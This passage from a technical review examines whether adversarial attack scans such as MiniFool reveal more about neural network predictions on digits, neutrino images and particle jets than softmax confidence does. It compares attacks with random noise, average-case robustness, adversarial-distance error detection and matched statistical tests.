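An attack with the same mean squared change can make every change lower the margin, which reduces it by up to

s × G × √N

For a digit with 784 pixels, √N is 28, so the attack is 28 times as effective as noise of the same size. For a jet with just over 600 input quantities, the factor is about 25.

For an input with a margin of 4 (a score of 0.98), 784 pixels and G = 0.28, MiniFool flips the prediction at s = 0.72. Noise at that strength typically moves the margin by only 0.2, so flipping the prediction would take a fluctuation of almost 20 standard deviations, which never happens in practice. For noise at the nominal uncertainty to flip one in six noisy copies of an input with this margin, G would have to be 4, and MiniFool would then flip the input at about s = 0.05, far below a threshold just under 1.

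An analyst can make the same check from the recorded size of the change. In the linear model, multiplying the smallest root-mean-square change that flips the prediction, measured in nominal uncertainties, by √N gives the number of standard deviations of noise needed to flip it. With 784 pixels, a change of 0.3 corresponds to 8.4 standard deviations. A change of 0.05 corresponds to 1.4, so noise would flip the prediction about 8% of the time.

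Fawzi and colleagues proved that the gap between random and adversarial robustness grows as the square root of the number of inputs for linear classifiers. They also measured the gap for a linear classifier that separated 4s from 5s in MNIST. The average attack needed an L2 change of 0.08, whereas random noise could reach a size of 0.97 before more than 1% of the noisy copies changed class, a ratio of 12. The square root of the 784 pixels is 28, but the 1% limit puts the boundary 2.3 standard deviations of the noise away, which reduces the ratio to 28 / 2.3, or 12. For two classifiers with curved boundaries, the ratios were 11 and 10.

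The gap is also large in deep networks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, compared attacks and noise on CIFAR-10 photographs that a network had classified correctly. With an L∞ limit of 4/255, 35% of the photographs kept their label under PGD attack, while 99.7% of copies with uniform random noise kept theirs. At 16/255, the figures were 0.05% and 97%.

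### What the p-values test

Flek and colleagues judged the changes to the misclassified electron neutrino plausible from their p-values. Each p-value is the probability that a random error in that pixel would be at least as large as the change, assuming a Gaussian error as wide as the nominal uncertainty. The smallest was 2.8%, or 2.2 standard deviations, which is unremarkable among so many pixels. They then combined all the p-values with Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms, and got an overall p-value of 1.

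If anything, the changes were too small to be measurement errors, not too large. Real errors of the assumed width would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 28 in every 1,000 pixels would fall below 2.8%. The combined p-value would also be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means the changes were unusually small overall.

However, the p-values depend only on the size of each change, not its sign. Reversing every change would leave the p-values the same, but in the linear model it would raise the score of the original class instead of lowering it. The p-values therefore can't measure how unlikely random errors are to line up in the damaging direction. A more direct test is to add random errors to the original image many times and count how often the prediction flips. If none of 1,000 noisy copies flips, the chance of a flip is below about 0.3%,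 with 95% confidence.

### Average-case robustness

This test estimates average-case robustness, the share of points around an input that get the same label as the input. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024), which uses this term, argues that an attack doesn't measure differences in this share. If 1% of the points around one input get a different label and 99% of those around another do, a perfect attack limited to those regions succeeds on both inputs.

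For a linear model with two classes and Gaussian noise, the share has an exact formula:

share that keep the label = Φ(m / (s × G))

Here m is the original margin, and Φ(z) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The table applies the formula to the input with m = 4 and G = 0.28, ignoring the limits on brightness.

| s | Under MiniFool | Noisy copies that keep the label |
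|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Not flipped | Practically 100% |
| 1 | Flipped | Practically 100% |
| 5 | Flipped | 99.8% |
| 10 | Flipped | 92% |
| 20 | Flipped | 76% |

In this model the share never drops below 50%, however strong the noise, so the curve has no flip threshold. An analyst has to choose a cut-off instead. The share falls to 95% at about s = 8.7, which is 12 times the MiniFool threshold.

The two measures can even rank inputs differently. Suppose input A has m = 1 and G = 0.1, and input B has m = 4 and G = 0.3, both with 784 pixels. At the nominal uncertainty, it would take noise of 10 standard deviations to flip A and 13 to flip B, so B is more robust to noise. But MiniFool flips B at s = 0.67 and A only at s = 1.0, because it gains more by removing B's higher score.

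With more than two classes, noise can push an example across several boundaries at once, so adding up the separate probabilities would count some flips twice. Han and colleagues avoid this with a multivariate normal distribution that accounts for the angles between the boundaries. For deep networks, they replace the network near the input with a linear approximation, which works best when the noise is weak. Plain sampling needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image to give a stable estimate, while their more accurate approximation needed about five. For 50 CIFAR-10 images, this cut the time on a graphics processor from 20 minutes to 6 seconds. The formula also allows errors that are correlated or differ between inputs, so an analyst could use the same uncertainties as in a MiniFool scan.

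Softmax scores were a poor substitute for average-case robustness. One reason is that an unaltered image has a single softmax score, whereas its average-case robustness depends on the noise level. Han and colleagues also trained a small network to sort CIFAR-10 images into those with high and low average-case robustness, and it was right for 92% of test images. When they sorted the images by softmax score instead, the same kind of network was right for only 58%. They take this as evidence that average-case robustness identifies vulnerable images better. Most directly, it shows that robustness to noise is linked to visible features of the image. Fragile images tended to have dull colours and an object that resembled its background, while robust ones tended to have bright objects that stood out.

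Robustness to noise also varied by class, with frogs more robust than aeroplanes. If a similar difference affected a MiniFool scan, a prediction could look fragile partly because of its class.

### Errors that push many inputs together

Still, one good reason to take a flip at s = 1 seriously is that many real errors aren't random. If a simulation misjudges how clear the ice is or how sensitive the detectors are, the errors in many pixels will be related, and their effects on the margin may add up instead of cancelling.

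*Shapes are not enough* develops this argument for particle physics. Physicists usually compare simulated and real data one quantity at a time, or in pairs, and often in a control region away from the events they want to study. They may therefore miss some errors, including those that affect only the events of interest. CONSERVAttack, which avoids visible changes in these comparisons, changed an average of 89% of predictions in a task separating Higgs bosons from background. The paper treats such results as an upper bound on the effect of unknown errors.

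But a systematic error must also have the right pattern. If every sensor reads 10% too high, all the pixels become brighter, whereas an attack brightens some and darkens others in a pattern tailored to each image. In a linear model with equal numbers of positive and negative weights of the same size, adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change the margin. To show that a systematic error could have flipped a prediction, an analyst would have to identify the error, estimate its size and apply it to the input, rather than just show that some pattern of the same size would flip the prediction.

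Wang and colleagues tested something between random noise and a tailored attack. They assumed the noise distribution was unknown and searched, within an L∞ limit, for the one that changed the most labels. If the distribution were unrestricted, the noise could always equal the attack's perturbation, so the result would be the worst case. In practice they used mixtures of Gaussians. One version required the same mixture for every image, which makes it the closest of their tests to a faulty instrument.

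At 4/255, this shared noise left 97.5% of labels unchanged, compared with 99.7% for uniform noise. At 16/255, it left 73% unchanged, compared with 97% for uniform noise and almost none under PGD. Errors with a shared pattern can change many more labels than independent noise, but in this experiment they changed far fewer than an attack did. The search probably did not find the worst noise, because a version that could adapt the noise to each image left 84% of labels unchanged at 16/255, when it should have changed at least as many labels as the shared noise.

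*Shapes are not enough* also ran a direct test on real collisions. It trained networks to tell attacked simulated events from unaltered ones, then applied them to data that the CMS experiment recorded in 2012. The networks classified real events as unaltered about as often as simulated ones, although the results for real events varied more between networks. In this task, at least, the simulation's actual errors did not look much like an attack. The result doesn't rule out attack-like errors in individual events or in a different detector such as IceCube.

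In their 2026 follow-up, Flek and colleagues describe the effect of their constrained attack as an envelope within the assumed uncertainties, not as a bias that must exist in nature. The same reading is fair for a MiniFool flip at s = 1. The flip shows that a pattern of errors of roughly the assumed size would change the prediction, but not whether any real process produces that pattern.

### Correlated errors and correlated inputs

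In the linear model, accounting for correlated errors with a covariance matrix changes G. When two sensors tend to err in the same direction, G rises if both readings move the margin the same way and falls if they move it in opposite directions.

Even with a covariance matrix, the factor of √N remains if the analyst divides the size of the change by the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and s = 1, the attack could then put the whole allowed change into one shared error and push it 28 standard deviations from zero. If that error were a 10% uncertainty in overall calibration, the attack could change the calibration by 280%. Reporting the total without dividing by N fixes this. The square root of that total, measured at s = 1, is the number of standard deviations of combined error needed for the flip, so a total of 4 corresponds to a two-standard-deviation error.

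Correlations between errors are different from correlations between input quantities. Neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit usually have similar brightness, even if their measurement errors are independent. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that targets the relationships between input quantities. The attack makes a histogram of each quantity's values across the dataset, picks some of an input's quantities at random, and replaces each with a random value from its histogram. It repeats this until the predicted class changes, up to 100 times in their tests.

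Every replacement value is ordinary on its own, but the combination may be impossible. In a particle collision, for example, the energies may no longer add up. The group tested the attack on six tasks, including two in particle physics and others involving handwritten digits, weather forecasts and deaths in intensive care. The attack succeeded more often when it replaced more quantities, so the number of replaced quantities could serve as the attack strength in a scan. Such a scan would measure how much a prediction depends on relationships between inputs. It couldn't show whether measurement error might have flipped the prediction, because a replacement value can be far outside the original value's uncertainty.

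### What each uncertainty model supports

Each MiniFool experiment assumed different measurement errors, which limits what its values of s can mean. The digit experiment set each pixel's uncertainty equal to its brightness, which doesn't describe the errors of a real scanner or camera and favours images with little ink. In the linear model, doubling the number of inked pixels lowers the flip threshold by about 30%, other things being equal. A "1" may therefore look more robust than an "8" only because the attack has fewer pixels to change.

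The 10% assumed for neutrino signals is closer to a real instrument, but it leaves out the random variation in the number of photons that arrive. If a pixel records four photons on average, repeated identical events would typically vary by two, or 50%. This variation falls to 10% only at 100 photons. One of the seven candidates produced about 6,000 recorded photons in total, so at most about 60 of its pixels can have reached that level. For fainter pixels, the assumed 10% is smaller than the natural variation between events. A threshold of s = 1 is therefore a reasonable reference point for calibration errors in bright pixels, but not for everything that could have changed the image.

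For jets, the common scale of 1 applies equally to a precisely measured angle and a poorly measured momentum. Flek and colleagues conclude that DeepJet is very robust to perturbations smaller than 0.02% of the normalised inputs, but nobody can convert that figure into a measurement error. More realistic uncertainties could change which of two jets flips first.

In the first version of the MiniFool paper, Flek and colleagues wrote that a scan can quantify the robustness of a network's decision. In the revised version, they wrote that robustness can be "assessed", and noted that s gives only a relative score when the uncertainties are unknown. The weaker wording fits the experiments better. When the uncertainties are unknown, an analyst can compare inputs that went through the same network and scan, but can't attach a probability to a flip at a given s.

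### When the flip is correct

At high attack strengths, the altered input may belong to another class. Fawzi and colleagues tested classifiers on images of 4s and 5s, and found that the average L2 distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72. A change of that size can turn a typical 4 into an actual 5, and a smaller one may be enough, since their 2,000 training images can't include every possible 5. The linear classifier's prediction flipped at an average distance of 0.08, which is far too small a change to turn most of the digits into the other one. The prediction of the most robust classifier they tested flipped at 0.32.

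MiniFool can also alter an input so much that its correct label changes. For digits at s = 1, the attack can erase part of a stroke and open the loop of a 9, which makes it a 4. The six robust neutrino candidates flipped only when the assumed uncertainty was about as large as the signal. A change that large could remove one of the two flashes that distinguish a tau neutrino, and "electron neutrino" would then be a sensible answer. The altered input near the flip threshold is worth inspecting, or comparing with real examples of the new class, because the network should change its prediction if a 9 has visibly become a 4.

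## Does the scan reveal anything that the original confidence does not?

Wrong predictions flipped sooner than right ones in all three MiniFool experiments, but the difference may come entirely from their logit margins. Wrong predictions usually start with smaller margins, which take smaller changes to remove. They would therefore flip sooner even if the network responded to attacks in the same way whether it was right or wrong. In that case, a scan would be a slow way to measure something the softmax score already shows.

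### How much can the starting margin explain?

In the linear model, a prediction flips when the attack strength ε reaches m/W, where m is the original margin and W is the rate at which the attack can reduce it. If W is 100 for every image, and the margin is 8 for a typical correct prediction and 2 for a typical wrong one, the correct prediction flips at ε = 0.08 and the wrong one at 0.02. The two groups' curves would be far apart, but sorting the images by flip threshold would give the same order as sorting them by margin. The scan adds information only if W tends to be larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin.

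MiniFool's flip thresholds depend less on the margin than those of a fixed-budget scan. In the two-class model, if two inputs are equally sensitive to the nominal uncertainties but have margins of 1 and 8, the second has a flip threshold in s about 3 times as high as the first, compared with 8 times in a fixed-budget scan. A difference in confidence alone could still separate two groups of curves.

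This problem is probably worst for the digits. The misclassified group included nearly all of the network's errors, even those where one digit scored barely higher than another. The correct group was a small sample of predictions, most of which such an accurate network probably made with high confidence. The gap between the two average curves is expected from those differences in starting confidence.

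Flek and colleagues describe the correctly classified and misclassified jets as having similarly high confidence, but the two groups could share a minimum score of 87% and still differ in their scores above it. Suppose half the jets above the minimum have a score of 0.90, the other half have a score of 0.99, and these scores are calibrated. The classifier would then be wrong about 100 of every 1,000 jets at 0.90 and 10 of every 1,000 at 0.99. About 91% of the misclassified jets would have the lower score, compared with 48% of the correctly classified ones. The average margin would be 2.4 for the misclassified jets and 3.5 for the correctly classified ones, so with equal W the correctly classified jets would flip at strengths about 40% higher on average.

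The neutrino result is harder to explain this way. One candidate flipped just below s = 1 and six near s = 10, although all seven had margins of at least 4.6. If all seven were equally sensitive to the nominal uncertainties, the six robust candidates would need margins of almost 60 under the two-class model, and their scores would differ from 1 by less than 10⁻²⁵. Confidence is unlikely to account for the whole gap, but the events may differ in sensitivity for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how much light they produced.

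### Errors that confidence did not predict

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, compared images with similar confidence. They measured how much each image had to change before its predicted class changed, then subtracted the change that was usual at that level of confidence:

adversarial distance = MAE(x⁰, xᵃ) − F(p)

MAE is the mean absolute difference per pixel between the original image x⁰ and the altered image xᵃ. F(p) is the expected MAE for a prediction with confidence p, taken from a smooth curve fitted to all the images. If images with a confidence of 0.90 typically need an MAE of 0.020 before the prediction changes, and the prediction for one of them changes at 0.008, its adversarial distance is 0.008 − 0.020 = −0.012. The calculation doesn't use the true classes.

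They used the Boundary Attack to find the altered images. It starts from an image that the classifier already assigns to another class, for example because of heavy noise, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that would return the prediction to the original class. It needs only the predicted classes, not the gradient.

All the classifiers had two classes, so predictions with equal confidence have equal logit margins. A negative adversarial distance therefore identifies predictions whose margin falls unusually steeply for its size as the attack gets stronger, which the softmax score does not show.

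The group calibrated each classifier by temperature scaling on separate validation images, so that they would not mistake ordinary overconfidence for a finding. They also used a different method for each dataset to make errors more likely, and searched the predictions for one class.

| Images | Likely source of errors | Predictions searched | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | No black cats in the training data | "Cat" | 81% |
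| Faces | Trained in colour, tested in greyscale | "Male" | 81% |
| Footwear | Trained for 75 rounds when 25 were enough | "Not shoe" | 94% |

For each dataset, they drew 2,000 predictions with a confidence above 65%, looked up the true classes of the 50 with the lowest adversarial distance, and repeated this 1,000 times with new draws. They then divided the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidences. For example, 20 predictions with a confidence of 95% should contain one error.

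On cats and dogs, the first 20 images chosen by adversarial distance contained four times as many errors as expected, and the first 50 more than twice as many. Random selection, picking the least confident predictions and two earlier search methods all found errors at almost exactly the expected rate. Adversarial distance also had the highest ratio of actual to expected errors on the other two datasets. On the faces, however, the other methods found nearly twice as many errors as expected, because the classifier was overconfident on greyscale images.

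Bennette and colleagues give a plausible reason for the result on cats and dogs. Many of the errors they found were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which the classifier had learned to associate with cats. The photographs also showed features typical of dogs, such as a dark nose, so a small perturbation was enough to change the classification.

This is good evidence that adversarial distance can contain information that confidence lacks, but the effect was limited. Even at four times the expected error rate, the first 20 predictions would include only four errors if each had a confidence of 0.95. The effect also faded quickly. If the ratio was 2.2 after 50 images, for instance, and their confidences were similar throughout, the last 30 of them contained errors at only the expected rate. Selecting the least confident predictions found more errors in total, although most of those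 errors were expected at such low confidences.

All 1,000 repetitions used the same classifier and drew from the same test images. They make it unlikely that the result came from a lucky selection of images, but they don't measure how often other classifiers would behave the same way.

### Distance against softmax confidence

A more recent experiment used ordinary photographs without planting errors in the data. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) estimated each image's L∞ distance to the decision boundary using FGSM and a binary search over attack strength. They then used that distance to predict whether the classifier was right.

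The table uses AUROC to compare distance with softmax confidence, both computed from the same networks. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC for the jets, but here it is the probability that a score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | Distance | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | WideResNet-28 | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-110 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
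| CIFAR-100 | 100 | WideResNet-28 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ResNet-110 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-50 | 0.847 | 0.868 |

Distance was better on CIFAR-10, about the same on CIFAR-100 and worse on ImageNet. This may be because FGSM follows a single direction, which may be more likely to miss the nearest boundary when there are many classes. Yan and Weng compared attacks only on CIFAR-10, where replacing FGSM with PGD raised the AUROC from 0.959 to 0.965.

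They had trained these networks with a method designed to move correctly classified training images away from the boundary and misclassified ones towards it, which should favour distance. But distance also did better on CIFAR-10 with standard training, scoring 0.926 compared with 0.898 for softmax confidence. The softmax baseline also had an advantage, because they calculated it after making a small gradient-based change to each image and had tuned the size of that change on validation data.

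Training a network to be more robust does not always make distance a better guide to errors. In one ResNet-18, adversarial training roughly quadrupled the median distance for correct predictions, from 0.0009 to 0.0033, and tripled it for wrong ones, from 0.00017 to 0.00049, but the AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.829 to 0.825. In a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955.

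An analyst who only wants to flag likely errors may not need a scan. Yan and Weng also tested a shortcut. For each rival class, it divides the original class's margin over that rival by the rate at which the margin falls along the FGSM direction, and it then takes the smallest result. This is the linear model's m/W, estimated at the original image. The shortcut's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.957, almost the same as the full search's, and it processed 825 images a second, compared with 9 for PGD.

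Yan and Weng also examined confident predictions separately by raising the minimum softmax score. Distance and the confidence-based scores both became worse at finding errors, but distance declined less. This suggests that distance helps with overconfident errors, although the test has the same weakness as the jet experiment, since confidence still varies above any minimum.

A scan can add little in a network where logit margin and distance to the decision boundary rank inputs similarly, as Ngnawé and colleagues found for most of their adversarially trained networks. Distance could rank inputs differently in the two exceptions, but that ranking wouldn't necessarily predict errors better, and the group warns that a fragile input can lie on either side of the boundary.

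### Can a weaker score still add something?

The direct way to test whether distance adds information to softmax confidence is to combine the two, and related methods have given mixed results. Comparing the two scores separately isn't enough, because distance could do worse than confidence on ImageNet and still identify some errors that confidence misses.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) tried this with a different distance, from an image's internal representation in the network to the average representation of its predicted class. Misclassified images tended to lie further from the average, but the AUROC of this distance was only 0.822, compared with 0.923 for softmax confidence. Adding the distance to a score that already combined two confidence measures lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881. A poor combination can therefore hide any useful information in a weak signal.

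Detavernier and De Bock had more success in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), where they found that robustness was competitive with measures of uncertainty for judging individual predictions, and that combining the two could do better than either. But they use the definition of robustness from *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025), which is the amount of uncertainty about the model itself that a prediction could withstand, rather than a distance in input space. Their result supports the general idea that robustness and confidence can complement each other, but not the use of an attack to measure robustness.

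### Small changes that added nothing

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested mild image changes instead of attacks. They rotated each image by 2 degrees, raised its brightness and contrast by 10% each, added faint noise, blurred it slightly and compressed it as a JPEG. Their consistency score was high if most of these six changes did not change the predicted class and the confidence barely moved.

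The 201 evaluations covered five groups of classifiers and several collections of photographs and retinal scans. On unaltered data, the consistency score had a lower average AUROC for detecting errors than softmax confidence did in every group.

| Classifiers | Evaluations | Softmax | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Pretrained transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
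| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Small ensembles | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

For the first group, the deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the consistency score took 8 to 15 times as much computing time. Among predictions with a softmax score of at least 0.90, the number of changes that did not alter the class was no better than chance at finding errors.

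Kalita and Singh explain this with an inequality. Let Δ be the list of changes in the logits, which they call the displacement, and let ‖Δ‖ be its Euclidean length. If the predicted class flips, then

m ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

The prediction can flip only if some rival class's logit gains at least m on the original class's logit. The shortest displacement that achieves this lowers the original logit by m/2 and raises the rival's by m/2, so its length is m/√2. For the handwritten 9, with logits of 5 for "9" and 2 for "4", moving both to 3.5 produces a tie, with a displacement of about 2.12. Any change to the image, including an attack, that moves the logits by less than this leaves the prediction at "9".

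Whether a prediction flips thus depends on its margin and on the displacement. The original output already contains the margin, so the scan can add information only through the displacement. Kalita and Singh prove that the displacement does not help if, among images with identical original logits, it is statistically independent of whether the prediction is right. In that case, no score that combines flips and confidence changes with the original logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score based on those logits alone.

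The same argument applies to a scan, because the original logits and the displacement at each strength determine the score curve. In the linear model, the condition means W is no larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones with the same margin.

To check the condition, they sorted the images in each of 84 evaluations into ten groups by margin. Within each group, they used the average displacement size to separate right predictions from wrong ones. The mean AUROC was 0.515, and the AUROC exceeded 0.5 in only 37 of the 84 evaluations. Adding the displacement and the number of unchanged labels to a model that already used the margin improved its AUROC by 0.003.

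Running a network on several versions of an image can still help. For the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, averaging the confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies raised the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.939. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging estimates the original confidence better, whereas disagreement between versions only measures the same thing with more noise.

### When confidence itself is misleading

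Kalita and Singh found two exceptions, both in images that were already corrupted. One was heavy noise, which made the networks much too confident. On four types of noisy CIFAR-10 image, the consistency score beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most useful of the six changes because it removed some of the noise, so a prediction that changed after blurring had probably depended on the noise.

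This gain is difficult to use in practice because an analyst would need labelled examples of a similar problem. When a model was trained to combine consistency with confidence on other families of corruption and then tested on noise, the gain was only 0.002. It reached 0.067 when the training data included other types of noise.

The other exception was the task of separating attacked images from clean ones, whatever the network predicted. For PGD with a limit of 2/255, the consistency score had an AUROC of 0.83 and softmax confidence had 0.37. A value below 0.5 means the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones, so flagging high confidence instead would give 0.63. At 8/255, softmax confidence fell to 0.023, and the same reversal would give 0.98, compared with 0.73 for consistency. But a detector that flags high confidence would work only against attacks that raise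 confidence.

How hard an input is to attack can also help identify tampering. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) attacked each input, counted the iterations needed to change its class, and treated inputs that needed few as suspicious. The method works because most attacks stop soon after crossing the decision boundary. The tampered image is therefore still close to the boundary, and a second attack can easily push it back across.

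An attacker can weaken this signal by moving the image further into the wrong class, but this usually requires a larger and perhaps visible change. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) shows a similar effect for measures of uncertainty. In a sample image, uncertainty peaked near the attack strength where the predicted class changed, then fell as the network's confidence in the wrong class rose.

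Tampering can also make an image harder to flip instead of easier. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* that tampered images designed to withstand random noise took more steps to flip than natural ones, so their detector also flags inputs that are unusually hard to attack. A low flip threshold may therefore indicate tampering or an ordinary error, and a high threshold doesn't rule out either.

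### Why do the studies disagree?

Kalita and Singh applied the same mild changes to every image without taking the network into account, so their experiments were not an adversarial scan. A network can have a very large W even if it barely reacts to changes in brightness, rotation and blur. In the pretrained convolutional networks, the mild changes flipped only about 5% of predictions on average, so most images looked equally stable.

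Making the same changes stronger would not close the gap. When Kalita and Singh raised the strength of all six changes in steps, the AUROC of the consistency score fell from 0.903 to 0.755. Their proof applies to adversarial scans, but the figure of 0.515 doesn't, because they measured the displacement under mild changes.

The errors also had different causes. Bennette and colleagues deliberately created blind spots in their classifiers, for example by leaving black cats out of the training data. A classifier with a blind spot can be confident for a bad reason, much like the networks misled by noise or an attack. On ordinary test data, a larger share of errors may be borderline cases where low confidence is already enough warning.

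Bennette and colleagues also counted errors among only the most fragile predictions, while Kalita and Singh's AUROC covers the whole ranking. If the 20 most fragile of 2,000 predictions have four times the average error rate, they hold 4% of all errors. If the other 1,980 are in random order and errors are rare, the AUROC is about 0.515, the same as Kalita and Singh's figure. A signal with an AUROC this close to 0.5 could therefore still be useful for choosing 20 predictions to check.

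Finally, Kalita and Singh's test within margin groups probably missed many confident errors, for which a scan would be most useful. Each group had about 100 images, and they used only groups with at least five right and five wrong predictions. An accurate network rarely makes five errors in 100 predictions with large margins, so the test would often exclude those groups.

Together, the results make it likely that, in networks with blind spots, the scan adds some information beyond the original confidence. For ordinary errors, Yan and Weng's comparison is the most relevant because they used real attacks, but it doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of confidence.

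### The matched test

A decisive test has to compare correct and incorrect predictions that have the same margin before the attack. It needs labelled inputs that were not used to train or calibrate the network.

1. Record the predicted class and logit margin of each input.
2. Pair each wrong prediction with a correct one that has the same predicted class and almost the same margin.
3. Scan both inputs with the same attack and settings.
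4. Count the share of pairs in which the wrong prediction flips first, with ties counting as half.

If the scan adds nothing, the share should be close to 0.5. The margins within each pair must be close because the flip threshold depends on the margin. If the wrong predictions had even slightly smaller margins on average, they would flip first a little more often for that reason alone. For digits, the images in each pair should also have a similar amount of ink, since MiniFool's nominal uncertainties give the attack more freedom on images with more ink.

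The number of pairs limits how small an effect the test can detect. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 0.035, so only a share of about 0.57 or more would be clearly distinguishable from chance. Distinguishing 0.515 from 0.5 would take about 4,400 pairs. The MNIST test set doesn't contain enough errors for that, but a set of a million jets might. At a minute per scan, scanning both members of every pair would take about six days on one workstation.

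The analyst should then check whether the difference helps to predict correctness on new data. This requires fitting two models to one half of a labelled sample. One estimates the chance of an error from the margin alone, and the other uses both the margin and the flip threshold. The first model must be flexible enough to fit a curved relationship. Otherwise the threshold could improve the second model just by supplying information about the margin that the first model missed. With more than two classes, both models should also include the other logits, because two predictions with the same margin can have different logits for the remaining classes.

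If the second model predicts errors better on the other half of the sample, the scan provides information that the original confidence does not. The comparison should cover confident predictions separately and count the errors among the most fragile inputs, because the scan could be useful there even if the average improvement is small.

Flek and colleagues could run a first version on the jets with little extra work. They could keep the 100 misclassified jets and replace the 100 correctly classified ones, which they chose at random, with correctly classified jets that have matching margins. The misclassified jet would have to flip first in about 60 of the 100 pairs for the result to differ clearly from chance.

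## When does a flat curve mean only that the attack failed?

A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can run through the model to confirm that the prediction flips at that strength. If an attack fails, a flip may still exist that the search missed. The measured flip threshold is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a flat curve can mean either that the prediction is robust or that the search was poor. A lower bound requires a proof, such as those from the verifier that Bosman and colleagues used.

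The bound can be loose even for a good attack. On one MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack found flips at a median distance of 3.24. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced an attack that found them at 1.15, so the older attack's estimate of the network's typical robustness was almost three times too high.

### How confidence can stop the search

For a confident prediction, MiniFool's cost function can have one minimum near the original image and another past the decision boundary. The curves calculated earlier rely on the attack always finding the lower minimum, but a real optimiser starts at the original image, close to the first minimum, where the squared softmax score has almost no slope.

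In the two-class example with an original margin of m = 8, the best solution flips the prediction at K = 9.2, where K is proportional to the attack parameter s. The local minimum near the original image doesn't disappear until K is about 33. Until then, plain gradient descent with small steps stops there, with the score still above 0.999. Just below K = 33, the image it finds has a total loss of almost 1, while the best image has a loss of 0.11. The scan would overstate the flip threshold by a factor of 3.6.

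| Original margin | Original score | Best solution flips at K | Gradient descent flips at K | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 7.0 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 9.2 | 33 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 11.3 | 90 | 8 |

For a large margin m, gradient descent stays stuck until K is about e^((m − 1)/2). Adding two units of margin therefore multiplies the apparent threshold by about 2.7, but raises the true threshold by only about two units of K.

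This could exaggerate the difference between right and wrong predictions, because right ones usually start with larger margins. It also weakens the argument that confidence can't explain the neutrino result. With plain gradient descent, the six robust candidates would need margins of only about 9.3 (a score of 0.9999), rather than almost 60, to flip at ten times the attack strength that flips the fragile one. The scan might still separate simulated signal from background if every event went through the same attack, but it would measure confidence more than distance.

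MiniFool, however, uses Adam, which may escape the near minimum. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its first step moves every pixel by about one learning rate, however small the gradient is. Take the earlier digit example, with 784 pixels that each have a nominal uncertainty of 0.1 and a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. At K = 9.2, s is 1.17, and the learning rate that Flek and colleagues use for scans, 0.1 × s, is 0.117. The first step then lowers the margin by 9.2, which moves the image past the decision boundary, though later steps could move it back. At the default learning rate of 0.00001, the first step lowers the margin by less than 0.001, and Adam would probably settle in the near minimum.

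Flek and colleagues found that smaller learning rates gave identical results, which suggests that their steps were small enough. But the results would also be identical if every run had stopped in the same nearby minimum.

### Attacking scores or logits

Carlini and Wagner tested seven loss functions on 1,000 random MNIST cases, using each to push the image towards a chosen wrong digit. The two that used logits always succeeded, as did the two that used the logarithm of a softmax score. The three that used softmax scores directly succeeded in only 44–55% of cases when the chosen digit was random, and in 17–24% when it was the hardest of the nine to reach. These rates are for one of the three methods they tried for keeping pixels within the brightness range. MiniFool doesn't choose a wrong class, but its squared score has the same flat region as the three losses that often failed.

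The average size of the successful changes hid these failures. For the hardest digits, one of the score-based losses had an average L2 change of 2.93, compared with 6.03 for the paper's preferred logit loss. The score-based loss looks twice as good only because its average covers just the 18% of cases where it succeeded, presumably the easy ones. An average over flip thresholds has the same problem if it leaves out the inputs that never flipped.

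Defensive distillation shows how badly a failed attack can mislead people. Its inventors trained a network with the logits divided by a large constant, typically 100, and removed the division afterwards. This made the logits roughly 100 times larger, and the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that the scores were so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Their own attacks, which used the logits, succeeded on every image. When the attack targeted a random wrong digit, the average L2 change was 2.2 with distillation and 1.76 without it, so the defence increased the measured distance by about a quarter. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) repaired an older attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes, after which the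 attack succeeded on 96.4% of images.

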